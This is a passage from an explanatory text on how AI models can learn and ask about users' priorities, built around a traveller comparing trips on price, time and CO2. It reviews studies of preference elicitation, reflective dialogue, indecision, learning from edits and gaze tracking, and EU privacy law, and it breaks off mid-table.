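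A sentence with correct figures can still mislead by leaving something out. "E saves you four hours for only €20" is correct, but it omits the 155 kg. The program should therefore also check that the text mentions every criterion on which the two trips differ noticeably. Suggested ways out of a conflict need a similar check, because an assistant that only ever suggests relaxing the time limit treats time as the least important criterion without saying so.

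An LLM can also make errors before the calculation starts, when it turns a request into something a planner can use. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested this on informal goals for video game tests and found that current models are often right but make subtle errors. Fouilhé and colleagues switched this translation off in their study so that everyone worked on the same problem, but their system does tell users how it has understood a question before it answers. If the traveller says she doesn't want to get home too late and the assistant replies "I'm looking for arrivals before 8 p.m.", she can correct it before it rules out the right trip.

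The traveller shouldn't have to see all this checking. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that experts who were shown explanations for an industrial control system skipped the detailed breakdowns and went straight to the recommendation. They also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". The assistant can therefore begin with one sentence, such as "E gets you there four hours sooner than F, but costs €20 more and emits about seven times as much CO2", and put the two rows of the table underneath.

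## How can a system ask people directly about their priorities?

An assistant that has explained how E differs from F still doesn't know which one the traveller wants. It can ask her, but a full answer may require her to think about much more than the assistant needs to know.

### One choice instead of a number

Suppose the assistant knows that an hour is worth €20 to her, but not what price she puts on a kilogram of CO2. If we call that price c, each trip has a total cost:

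total cost = price + 20 × hours + c × kilograms

| Trip | Total cost |
|---|---|
| E | €200 + 180c |
| F | €260 + 25c |
| B | €260 + 30c |
| A | €270 + 20c |
| D | €270 + 160c |

E has the lowest total when c is below about €0.39, F from there to €2, and A above €2. B and D never have the lowest total, because B never costs less than F and D never costs less than A.

The assistant could ask her for c, but she would struggle to say whether it is 60 cents or €1.60, and F is best either way. It is easier to ask whether she prefers E or F. If she picks E, the assistant can book it. If she picks F, that is the right trip unless c is above €2, which the assistant could check by asking whether she prefers F or A.

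The shortcut relies on an hour being worth €20 to her. If it is worth €25, B is the best trip whenever c is between about 47 cents and €2, and an assistant that asked only about E and F would not detect this.

### Five ways of asking

In swing weighting, the traveller imagines a trip with the worst figure in every column (€210, 9 hours and 180 kg). She chooses the figure she would most like to change to the best in its column, gives that change 100 points, and scores the other changes relative to it. The machine divides each score by the total to get the weights. Suppose she gives 100 points each to saving €120 and saving 6 hours, and 50 to avoiding 160 kg. Her weights are then 40%, 40% and 20%, which makes an hour worth €20 and a kilogram 37.5 cents, so the machine picks E. Few people could say whether they meant 50 points or 55, but if she had given emissions 55, a kilogram would be worth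 about 41 cents and the machine would pick F.

Even swaps, the method that Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa proposed, needs no weights. The traveller changes the options on paper, one trade-off at a time, until one of them dominates. To compare E with F, she imagines that F takes 4 hours instead of 8, and names the fare that would make this faster trip exactly as good as the real one. She values an hour at €20, so she says €180. Both trips now take 4 hours, so she can cross out the time column. Next she imagines E with 25 kg of emissions instead of 180. If that reduction is worth €50 to her, E becomes a 4-hour trip with 25 kg of emissions at €170, which is better than the altered F, but if it is worth €70, F is better.

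The machine only has to spot dominated options and columns where all the figures are the same. The traveller does most of the work, and might need eight swaps to compare all five trips. She also has to name exact amounts, as in the matching task in Tversky and colleagues' road safety experiment, so her answers may give too little weight to the criterion she would put first when choosing.

Pairwise choices take less effort from her. She says which of two trips she prefers, and the program rules out the exchange rates that contradict her answer. If the value of an hour is also unknown, her choice of E over F implies that an hour is worth more than €5 plus 38.75 times c. Ceyhan describes a 1976 method by Zionts and Wallenius that looks for weights consistent with such choices and uses them to propose better options. One careless click can rule out the right trip, though, unless the program treats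 each answer as uncertain evidence.

With target levels, she states the figures she hopes for and the machine looks for the option that comes closest, as in the reference point method described earlier. This can find compromises that a weighted total always misses. A traveller who doesn't care about emissions might have three options: F, E and a new trip that costs €112 and takes 6.5 hours. Nothing dominates the new trip, but it never has the lowest total, whatever value the traveller puts on an hour. At €5 an hour, for instance, E and F both come to €140 and the new trip to €144.50. But if the traveller set targets of €110 and 6.5 hours, the machine would pick the new trip.

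NIMBUS, a method by Kaisa Miettinen and colleagues, starts from an existing option. The person sorts the criteria into those to improve, those to improve up to a stated level, those to hold, those that may worsen to some extent, and those that may change freely. The system then runs one or more searches based on these choices and returns up to four new options. Starting from B, the traveller might ask for a faster trip at no extra cost, with up to 200 kg of CO2, and get E. If she accepts only 100 kg, no trip meets her request. She has to say what may get worse, but doesn't need to name an exchange rate.

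### Choosing the most informative question

If the assistant can ask only one or two questions, it shouldn't waste them on answers it can predict. At €20 an hour, anyone who would rather pollute less prefers B to D, so that question would teach it nothing. A common measure of what a question teaches is

information = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability, as far as the machine can tell, that the person will pick the first option. The result is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the machine is already certain.

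However, an answer can be hard to predict and still hardly matter. Suppose the assistant thinks c is equally likely to be 20 cents, 60 cents or €2.40. The traveller would pick E over F only in the first case, and A over F only in the last, so both questions provide the same 0.92 bits. But their effects on the booking are very different:

- Without asking, the assistant should book F. This is €29 worse than E in the first case and €2 worse than A in the last, so the average loss is about €10.30.
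- If it asks about E and F, the average loss falls to about 70 cents.
- If it asks about F and A, the average loss is still about €9.70.

A better rule is therefore to ask the question that reduces the expected loss the most, and to stop when even that question would reduce it too little to justify bothering her. The calculation assumes that she answers reliably, but people's answers can vary from day to day when the options are close.

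### Requests in ordinary language

All of these methods require people to answer in a fixed format. With ParetoChat, Ceyhan lets managers type what they want, and an LLM translates this into settings for an optimiser. It can set weights, put the criteria in a strict order of priority, set targets, or optimise one criterion while limiting the others. In his example, a manager wants deliveries to be both cheap and fast:

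| Request | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance both equally | Equal weights | €9,000, 36 minutes |
| A delivery time of around 30 minutes | A target of 30 minutes | €25,000, 34 minutes |
| Something in between | Equal weights, within the range of the first two results | €14,000, 35 minutes |

ParetoChat divides the work among several LLM agents. One identifies what kind of message the manager has sent, another chooses the settings, and others present the result and record the manager's reaction. Ordinary software does the calculations, as in Fouilhé and colleagues' planning system. ParetoChat also shows the manager which settings it used, so that they can correct them.

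Ceyhan tested ParetoChat, NIMBUS and a reference point method with an LLM in the role of the manager. The LLM couldn't see the formula that determined how good each solution was, but it could look up the score of any solution it received. It worked on two types of puzzle, with up to 15 requests per session. In the knapsack puzzles, it had to choose items that fit a limited capacity and did well on two, three or four goals. In the partition puzzles, it had to cover a set of elements without overlaps while keeping two kinds of cost low. Some of the formulas were weighted sums, and the others were curved so that improvements mattered less as a result approached the ideal.

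The table gives the shortfall from the best available solution, averaged over 30 runs. A shortfall of 100% would be the worst solution in the Pareto set.

| Puzzle and formula | ParetoChat | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 goals, weighted sum | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Knapsack, 3 goals, weighted sum | 4.2% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Knapsack, 4 goals, weighted sum | 6.5% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
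| Partition, weighted sum | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Knapsack, 2 goals, curved | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Knapsack, 3 goals, curved | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Knapsack, 4 goals, curved | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Partition, curved | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

ParetoChat was competitive on puzzles with weighted sums but came last on every puzzle with a curved formula. The simulated manager looked at fewer solutions with ParetoChat, five to seven on average compared with 9 to 25 for the other methods, but made a similar number of requests. This is because ParetoChat returns one solution per request and the others return several. ParetoChat took around four or five minutes of computing per session, while the others took less than a minute and a half. When Ceyhan set the simulated manager to continue for at least 15 rounds, it looked at about 11 solutions, and the shortfall with weighted sums fell from 4.2%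 to 1.7% for three goals and from 6.5% to 3.6% for four.

These results aren't evidence about people, because a simulated manager can look up an exact score for every solution, doesn't tire, and has fixed preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the requests and interpreted them, which may have made misunderstandings rarer than with a human manager. Ceyhan cites research by Korhonen and Wallenius, who found that people return to options they had rejected, make mistakes, and often stop after a few rounds.

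Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from Just Eat Takeaway, where it made translation errors. In one case, with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user asked it to minimise delivery delay and got a total of 288 minutes. The user then asked twice for the lowest delay it could achieve. The first time, the LLM reused the same weights and got the same result. The second time, it raised the weight on delivery delay from 80% to 90%, which cut the delay to 285 minutes. The LLM gave delivery delay strict priority only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method" by name.

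This error did little harm, since strict priority produced 285 minutes again, with slightly more pickup delay. But the user had to know a technical term, and ParetoChat is supposed to make that unnecessary. Later, the user asked for a solution between two others that had pickup delays of 4 and 5 minutes, and got one with a delay of 8. Just Eat Takeaway's optimiser doesn't accept limits on the figures, so the LLM could only adjust the weights, which didn't guarantee a result between the two.

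Ceyhan concludes that users need to see the settings and be able to correct them. That is sensible, but a manager who can't choose weights may not notice when the weights are wrong. It would be clearer to tell our traveller, "I assumed you'd accept 155 kg more CO2 to save four hours".

### Helping people form a preference

Better translation only helps people who already have a preference. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often don't have one, and that assistants should help them form preferences as well as ask for them. It uses a distinction from economics between search, experience and credence features. People already know what they want from a search feature, such as price, so asking them is enough. They need to see examples of an experience feature first, and they need an explanation of a credence feature. For our traveller, the fare could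 be a search feature, a journey with three changes an experience feature, and 180 kg of CO2 a credence feature.

They tested this idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could either answer a question or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. After getting help, they stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. So help often allowed people to answer, but any written preference counted as an answer, and the study didn't test whether people would stand by it later.

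Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which AI assistants advise simulated shoppers. Each shopper has a target product that a real person bought or rated highly, but at first the shopper knows only a few of the features they want. The assistant has up to five turns to ask questions, show examples or explain things, and then recommends five products. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

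Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to talk to the shoppers. None of the five models tested had a success rate above 56% for clothes, films or books, though newer models may do better. The models asked plenty of questions but didn't volunteer explanations. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions only to confirm what shoppers had already said clearly. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

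Simulated shoppers can't show what real people need. The researchers programmed these ones to form a preference about a credence feature only after an explanation, so an assistant that never explained anything was bound to do badly. The researchers also used past purchases to decide which features needed explaining. This made the author of a book a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, although real readers can often name a favourite author without an explanation. Choosing a different but equally good sweater also counted as a failure. The finding that the models tended to ask without explaining is more convincing, because anyone can see it in the conversations.

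*AcCoRD* (2026) simulates shoppers who want something unavailable and fall back on a second choice when the assistant can't find it. The simulation sets this second choice in advance, but a real traveller who learns that no trip is both fast and clean has to work out what she wants instead.

### Reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a dialogue that encourages people to reflect on their answers. In the first of two studies, 21 participants taught an LLM what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple computer game. In the game, four characters each owned an orchard, and participants judged one character's behaviour as it moved around picking apples.

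The program sorted recordings of the game into groups and showed one from each. Participants explained in a few sentences whether the character was being respectful. The LLM then guessed what they were basing this on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as whether it picked up rubbish. Participants replied and could revise their earlier explanations. Finally, the LLM judged new recordings and asked about the one it was least sure of, using the formula

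uncertainty = 1 − |probability of "respectful" − probability of "disrespectful"|

This is the rule of asking about the least predictable answer, without any estimate of how much the answer matters.

Participants then labelled 50 recordings, and the researchers checked how well the LLM predicted 20 of these labels. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, it scored 68% with the reflective dialogue and 59% without it. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, and the LLM predicted 65% of their decisions with the dialogue and 53% without it.

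The dialogue may have improved the predictions partly by changing people's minds. Several participants said that the LLM's suggestions had altered their idea of respect, and they labelled the recordings after receiving these suggestions. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a longer account of the same studies, reports that the comparison system used only what people had written before the reflective part, so it may have been predicting from views they no longer held. It would also have lacked their answer about the uncertain recording, although the 2025 paper suggests that it had such answers.

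The dialogue also took about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second, while participants needed less than 14 minutes in the first and 12 in the second to label all 50 cases. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels, which would take seven or eight minutes to provide, scored 59% in the first study and 79% in the second. So for the car accidents, simple labels were quicker and more accurate than the dialogue.

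The dialogue did better for respect, perhaps because people meant such different things by the word. They used 12 different criteria, and only one pair of participants relied on the same ones. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, no better than guessing. Blair and colleagues suggest using such dialogues where people disagree a lot and examples are scarce. Our traveller is unlikely to want a 16-minute conversation about every trip, but she might accept one if the assistant will be booking her travel for years.

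### People who cannot or will not choose

Some people remain undecided even after reflection. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people 15 questions about which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. One group could also choose to flip a coin, while the other had to pick a patient.

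| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |

People in one group could flip a coin instead of choosing between patients, and did so in 30% of their answers. People in the other group had to choose, and the more popular patient got 83% of their answers. If undecided people found the patients equally deserving, they should have split evenly, and the figure would have been about 77%. If it were safe to ignore undecided people, it would have been about 89%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient. Many of these people seem to have leaned one way but not wanted to make the decision, and forcing them to answer makes this look like a firm preference.

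McElfresh and colleagues describe several reasons for indecision and turn them into formulas. In one, people flip a coin when the options seem about equally good:

probability of a coin flip = e^λ ÷ (e^λ + e^d + e^−d)

Here d is how much better one option seems than the other, and λ is the person's readiness to flip a coin. With λ = 1, the probability is 58% when the options seem equal and 27% when d is 2. In another formula, people tend to avoid choosing unless one option is better in every respect. Such a traveller would hesitate over every pair of our five trips. Others may hesitate because neither option is good enough or both are very attractive. In moral cases, some people also want someone else to take responsibility.

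An assistant should respond differently to each of these reasons. If two trips seem equally good to the traveller, it can book either. If she dislikes both, it should look for others. If she is torn between time and emissions, it can show her what she would give up with each trip, and if she thinks the decision belongs to her employer, it should ask the employer. It can find out which reason applies by offering answers such as "either is fine", "neither will do", "I can't decide" and "that isn't up to me".

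LLMs are poor at simulating people's indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave similar kidney questions to nine models released in 2024 and 2025. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, and they rarely chose alternatives such as "I need more information" when the researchers offered those instead. The researchers also trained four smaller models on decisions by 132 people. These models flipped coins more often afterwards, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Testing a set of questions on a simulated traveller could therefore make them look easy to answer when many real travellers would want to skip some.

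If the form doesn't let people skip a question, a traveller who can't decide may pick E just to get to the next page. An assistant using the cost formula would then conclude that avoiding a kilogram of CO2 is worth less than 39 cents to her, and might book fast, high-emission trips for her from then on.

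## What can a system learn about people's judgement without asking them?

An assistant that asks a lot of questions may get few answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 1% to 3% of users gave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But people also reveal something about their priorities while they do a task, through the trips they book, the text they correct and where they look. Recording a booking hardly intrudes on the traveller, but tracking her eyes intrudes much more, and recording her brain activity more still.

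### What one booking reveals

Suppose the traveller sees trips E and F with all their figures and books F. The assistant knows that an hour is worth €20 to her. It thinks that c, the price she puts on a kilogram of CO2, is either €0.10 or €1, and that both are equally likely. It can calculate the total cost of each trip with the formula from the previous section, but people don't always pick the trip with the lower total. The assistant therefore assumes that

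chance of picking F = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.02 × (cost of E − cost of F)))

This gives 50% when the two trips cost the same, and more as E becomes more expensive.

| Value of c | Total cost of E | Total cost of F | Chance of picking F |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | €218 | €262.50 | 29% |
| €1 | €380 | €285 | 87% |

Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that c is €1:

(0.5 × 0.87) ÷ (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.29) = 0.75

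So the booking raises the probability from 50% to about 75%. If she had booked E, it would have fallen to about 16%.

The 0.02 represents how reliably she picks the trip with the lower total, and the assistant has to guess it until it has seen many bookings. If it used 0.1, the same booking would raise the probability to 99%. The assistant could also be wrong about the value of her time. If an hour is worth only €5 to her and she doesn't care about emissions, E and F both have a total cost of €140, and she might well pick F. The assistant therefore can't tell from one booking whether she cares about the climate or has plenty of time.

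The inference fails if the screen showed only price and hours. Unless she guessed that the faster trip pollutes more, c could not have affected her choice. On the figures she saw, E cost €200 and F €260, so her chance of picking F was 23% whatever c was. The probability that c is €1 should therefore stay at 50%, but an assistant that ignored what was on the screen would still raise it to 75%.

The opposite mistake is more likely, because she would book E 77% of the time. The assistant would then conclude that she probably doesn't care about emissions and start booking E for her. If c is really €1, each of those bookings is €95 worse for her than F. So a log of choices is of little use unless it also records what the person could see when she chose.

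### Corrected drafts

When an assistant writes an email or an itinerary, people often correct it before using it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose a method called CIPHER that learns from these corrections:

1. The program finds the past tasks most similar to the new one, and an LLM merges the preferences it noted then into a short description, such as "bullet points, brief".
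2. The LLM writes a draft that follows the description.
3. The user edits the draft, and the program counts how many words or parts of words they added, deleted or replaced.
4. If there were few changes, the program saves the description it used. Otherwise the LLM writes a new one that would explain the edits.

The program looks for similar tasks because the same person may want an informal email to a friend and a formal one to a manager. Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with 200 rounds of each, and its drafts needed less editing than those from the methods they compared it with. However, GPT-4 simulated the user, with a fixed preference for each type of document, and edited every draft it judged not to meet that preference. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a theoretical study, also leaves tests with people to future work.

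Real people may edit less thoroughly. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants had to edit an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Their edits were "much rarer and smaller" than the researchers had anticipated. Some participants may have been satisfied with the paragraph, while others may not have wanted to bother editing it. CIPHER would treat both cases as confirmation that it had inferred their preferences correctly. One of the prompts in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) similarly tells an LLM to infer preferences from the changes people have made "(or not made)".

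An edit also doesn't show why the user made it. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an agent that drafts plans and emails for contacting people, and an LLM that summarises how the user changes them. The LLM's instructions include an example in which the user removes Tracy and Jack from a plan but keeps others such as Tanya and Adam, "who are both faculty members". The user may have chosen by faculty status, or Tracy and Jack might be on holiday. If our traveller replaces E with B in a draft itinerary, she may care about emissions, or she may just dislike the airport.

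### Critiques and suggestions

In critiquing, a person reacts to an option with a request such as "like this, but cheaper". This takes slightly more effort than booking or editing, but she decides what to mention, so she never has to answer a question she has no view on.

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) gives the example of a student who asks for a low rent but doesn't mention at first that she would also like somewhere unfurnished and less than ten minutes from the university. The program shows her a furnished room for 400 francs. When she asks for something unfurnished, it shows a flat for 600 francs, 14 minutes away. When she asks for something closer, it shows one for 800 francs, 7 minutes away. She then asks for something cheaper, and the program returns to the flat for 600 francs because it keeps only her latest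 request. She never sees an unfurnished studio that costs 600 francs and is five minutes away, which a program that kept all her requests would have found.

People can also forget to ask for something because nothing on the screen reminds them of it. If all the laptops on display weigh about 3 kg, a shopper may never mention weight. Viappiani and colleagues therefore show suggestions alongside the best matches. A good suggestion is an option that would probably become one of the best matches if the person added one more request.

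Suppose our traveller has asked only for a low price, so the assistant shows her A. She may also have a maximum journey time in mind, and the assistant considers any maximum between 3 and 9 hours equally likely. The cheapest trip within her limit would be F if the limit is between 8 and 9 hours, E if it is between 4 and 8, and D if it is between 3 and 4. The assistant suggests E because it has a four-in-six chance of being that trip, while D and F have a one-in-six chance each. She might reply that she does want to get there sooner, or that 180 kg of CO2 is far too much, and the assistant would learn something new from either reply.

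The method can't suggest B at this stage because, as the scatterplots showed, some trips are better on both price and hours, and others are better on both price and emissions. It can suggest B only after she has mentioned a second criterion, so this method, too, can be slow to show a compromise.

Viappiani and colleagues tested suggestions on a website for student housing. Among 63 people who used it in the winter of 2004–2005, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial requests, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't. In a second study, 40 students searched both with and without suggestions, in an order that varied between students. They then looked through all 100 flats and said which was best for them. The table shows how many had found that flat in their searches.

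| Group | After the first search | After the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Started without suggestions | 45% | 80% (with suggestions) |
| Started with suggestions | 72% | 67% (without suggestions) |

Searching twice can't explain the rise from 45% to 80%, because the other group did no better on its second search. The simplest comparison is between the first searches, 45% and 72%, but with only about 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The suggestions also led people to state more preferences in both studies, which strengthens the overall evidence.

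The students also chose flats with about 7% higher rent when they saw suggestions. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were more satisfied. It could also mean that suggestions tempt people to spend more, which would give a travel company another reason to show them.

### Mouse movements

Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether software could learn people's preferences from how they read. Their dataset, IFLLM, comes from 59 crowd workers who asked LLMs about topics from Wikipedia. In 695 comparisons, a worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

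The researchers then trained a program to predict the workers' stated preferences from measurements such as how long the mouse stayed on each answer and how far down the text it went.

| Information the program used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Gaze and text length, without the mouse | 61% |
| Mouse and text length, without gaze | 63% |
| All three | 64% |

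Random guessing would score about 50%, so the text alone was almost useless. This is partly because all the answers came from good LLMs and the workers didn't know the topics well.

The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the program. Without this step, the mouse and gaze data together gave 61%, about five percentage points more than the text alone. Gaze added only about one point beyond the mouse data, which makes it hard to justify turning on somebody's webcam.

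The mouse was informative mainly because people had to scroll through long answers and tended to read further in the ones they liked. With short answers, the program relied more on gaze. A traveller looking at five trips in a table doesn't need to scroll, so a system might learn very little from her mouse.

Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight small LLMs, and had another LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, score the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from mouse data raised the scores by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text and 0.11 for the workers' own stated preferences. It is odd that predicted preferences worked better than the stated ones. One possible reason is that the training took account of how confident each prediction was, whereas the stated preferences came without any measure of confidence. Adding gaze to the mouse data reduced the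 improvement to 0.19, although it had made the predictions slightly more accurate.

### Gaze, faces and brain signals

Laboratory eye trackers are much more precise than webcams. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used one to record 30 people as they each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images. For each pair, participants picked the better image and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

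People looked at both images about equally until the last second before they chose. Their gaze then shifted towards the image they were about to pick, and in about 80% of choices they were looking at it when they pressed the key. A program that used only the last image they had looked at predicted 76% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Without this last look, it predicted 68% from measurements such as how long people had looked at each image. The differences in these measurements were small. On average, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other one for 2.13.

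For predicting choices, the eye tracker adds almost nothing to a click, which comes a second later and always shows what the person picked. Papadopoulos and colleagues agree that it may be premature to replace stated preferences with gaze data.

Gaze may be more useful as a measure of confidence, which a click doesn't show. People who were unsure switched between the images 0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 for those with high confidence. From the number of switches, a program could tell high confidence from medium or low in 66% of cases. It would have scored 55% by always guessing "medium or low", and 58% by using the time people took to decide, which any website can measure without a camera. The 66% may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best single measurement after comparing several, and a program that used all of them scored 62%.

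Even a rough measure of confidence could help with close calls, where people are most likely to give a different answer next week. If our traveller looks back and forth between B and E before booking E, the assistant should draw only a weak conclusion about her exchange rate.

In *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, Mohamed Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when people disagreed with an AI system. They told 30 people that a program had written captions for 154 photographs. Half the captions contained one wrong word, such as "orange" for "banana". Participants said whether they agreed with each caption while an eye tracker and a camera recorded their eyes and faces.

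The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of disagreements the program detected and the percentage of agreements it detected. Guessing would score 50%.

| How the program used gaze | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tested on people it had not seen before | 57% |
| Trained for each person, with the same settings for everyone | about 62% |
| Trained for each person, with the best settings for that person | 68% |

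The 68% figure is misleading because the researchers tried nine combinations of settings for each person and kept the best result, so luck will have raised the average. They also report a statistical test showing that each person's best combination beat the others, but this result was almost guaranteed because they had defined the best combination as the one with the highest score. For an assistant with a new user, 57% is the more relevant figure.

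Most participants kept a neutral expression, and adding the recordings of their faces to the gaze data made the predictions worse. People might react more visibly to an assistant that booked them on the wrong flight than to a wrong word in a caption, which is a mild annoyance. The study also tested whether people noticed mistakes, but a traveller can disagree with a choice even when it contains no mistake.

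Measuring brain signals requires more equipment. Mohamed Selim and colleagues describe research by Xu, Kim and others with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A brief signal called an error potential appears when someone notices a mistake, and researchers have used it as feedback to train software faster. But if the signal appeared after the assistant proposed E, it would not show whether the problem was the price, the time or the emissions. The traveller would also have to wear a cap of electrodes, when clicking "no" would be much easier.

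### Attention, habits and considered wishes

Better sensors would not solve every problem, because people also look at things they dislike. The traveller may look at E for a long time because it attracts her, because its 180 kg of CO2 shocks her, or because of where it is on the screen. Chang and colleagues found that people read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right, and paid attention to different parts of each.

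Attention can affect a choice as well as reflect it. In 2015, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues tracked people's eyes during moral decisions and asked for an answer once each person had looked long enough at an option the researchers had picked in advance. This made people more likely to choose that option. An assistant that tracks gaze to decide when to ask a question could therefore influence the answer, even by accident.

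Choices are better evidence than attention, but they can still differ from what people want on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan describe a mathematical model of someone who uses an online platform partly on impulse and partly after reflection. In this model, even a platform designed only to benefit its users can fail them if it measures benefit by how much they use it. It may keep people there for hours with little benefit, and changes that steadily increase use may eventually make them quit.

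*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared posts selected by Twitter's algorithm with the most recent posts from accounts that people followed. The algorithm selected posts based on predictions of what people would click on, like or reply to. It showed more angry posts and more attacks on political opponents. When asked what they wanted to see, users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had chosen.

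Our traveller could have the same problem. If she books late at night and always takes the fastest trip, her record will show six bookings of E, although she may have been meaning for months to take slower, cleaner trips. The assistant would make that change harder for her by putting E at the top every time.

However, the assistant shouldn't ignore the traveller's bookings and rely only on what she says. People sometimes state the wishes they would like to have, and their answers depend on how the question is put. Milli and colleagues also found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced angry content but might reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already share. If the traveller's bookings conflict with what she says, the assistant has learned that she is torn or that circumstances often get in her way. It should show her the conflict before deciding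 which to follow.

### Privacy and the law

A webcam that follows the traveller's eyes adds no work, doesn't interrupt her and never touches her, so it is non-invasive by the definition in the first section. She might still object to it more strongly than to a long questionnaire, because with a questionnaire she at least knows what she is revealing. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that companies could use gaze to work out people's preferences without their knowledge and then manipulate them. Mouse tracking raises a similar problem, because a website can record mouse movements without the browser permission it needs to use a camera.

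Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's face and behaviour. Anger and satisfaction are among its examples of emotions. An employer would therefore probably break the law by using a travel assistant that judged through a webcam whether staff were annoyed by a proposed trip.

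Learning from an employee's past bookings that she prefers clean trips is different, because a preference isn't an emotion and bookings aren't biometric data. It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring her preference from her gaze, because the definition of emotion recognition includes intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. European data protection law can apply in all these cases, including outside work and education.

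### Consent, correction and occasional checks

Mohamed Selim and colleagues conclude that the benefits of monitoring people's eyes and faces, at least with their methods, are unlikely to justify the loss of privacy. They recommend that future systems monitor only people who opt in, let them opt out easily, process the data on each person's own device without storing the video, and measure only at certain times. Given the accuracy figures, a simpler rule for a travel assistant may be to learn from bookings, edits and critiques and leave the camera off. Consent protects people less at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse.

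People also need to see what the assistant has inferred. Gao and colleagues store preferences as plain text partly so that users can read and change them. The traveller might see the note "You usually accept a longer journey to avoid emissions" and correct it to "Only when I'm travelling alone". She could not do this with a list of weights or a record of her eye movements. The note should also list the bookings it is based on, so that she can point out that her employer chose two of them.

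A note can sound right and still be wrong, and people may accept a flattering one without thinking, so their approval alone doesn't show that it is accurate. *From Weights to Words* (2026) sets out a stricter way to test such notes, using moral dilemmas with 450 people and films with 449. A program infers each person's preferences from their choices and describes them in words, and in some versions the person can confirm or remove these inferences. The researchers check whether the revised model predicts unseen choices better than the original does. They also ask people which summary they prefer, and which prediction they prefer when the two models disagree.

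Finally, the assistant can sometimes ask directly, especially when a mistake would be expensive. After the single booking of F, there was still a 25% chance that c was only €0.10. In that case F is €44.50 worse for the traveller than E, so booking F again without asking carries an expected loss of about €11, which may justify one short question. If later bookings raise the probability that c is €1 to 95%, the expected loss falls to about €2, and the assistant can usually book without asking. It should still ask again if it discovers that the emissions were hidden from her on the screen, because those bookings were then no evidence about c.

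## When should a system interrupt a person to ask?

The assistant can't reliably infer what price the traveller puts on a kilogram of CO2 from seeing her book F once. It could ask her, but she may be in a meeting, and she uses an assistant partly to avoid such questions. The usual rule is to ask when the expected improvement in the choice outweighs the disruption to the person.

### The value of one question

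Suppose the assistant has no bookings to learn from. As before, an hour is worth €20 to her, and c, her price for a kilogram of CO2, is equally likely to be €0.10 or €1.

| What the assistant does | Total cost if c = €0.10 | Total cost if c = €1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
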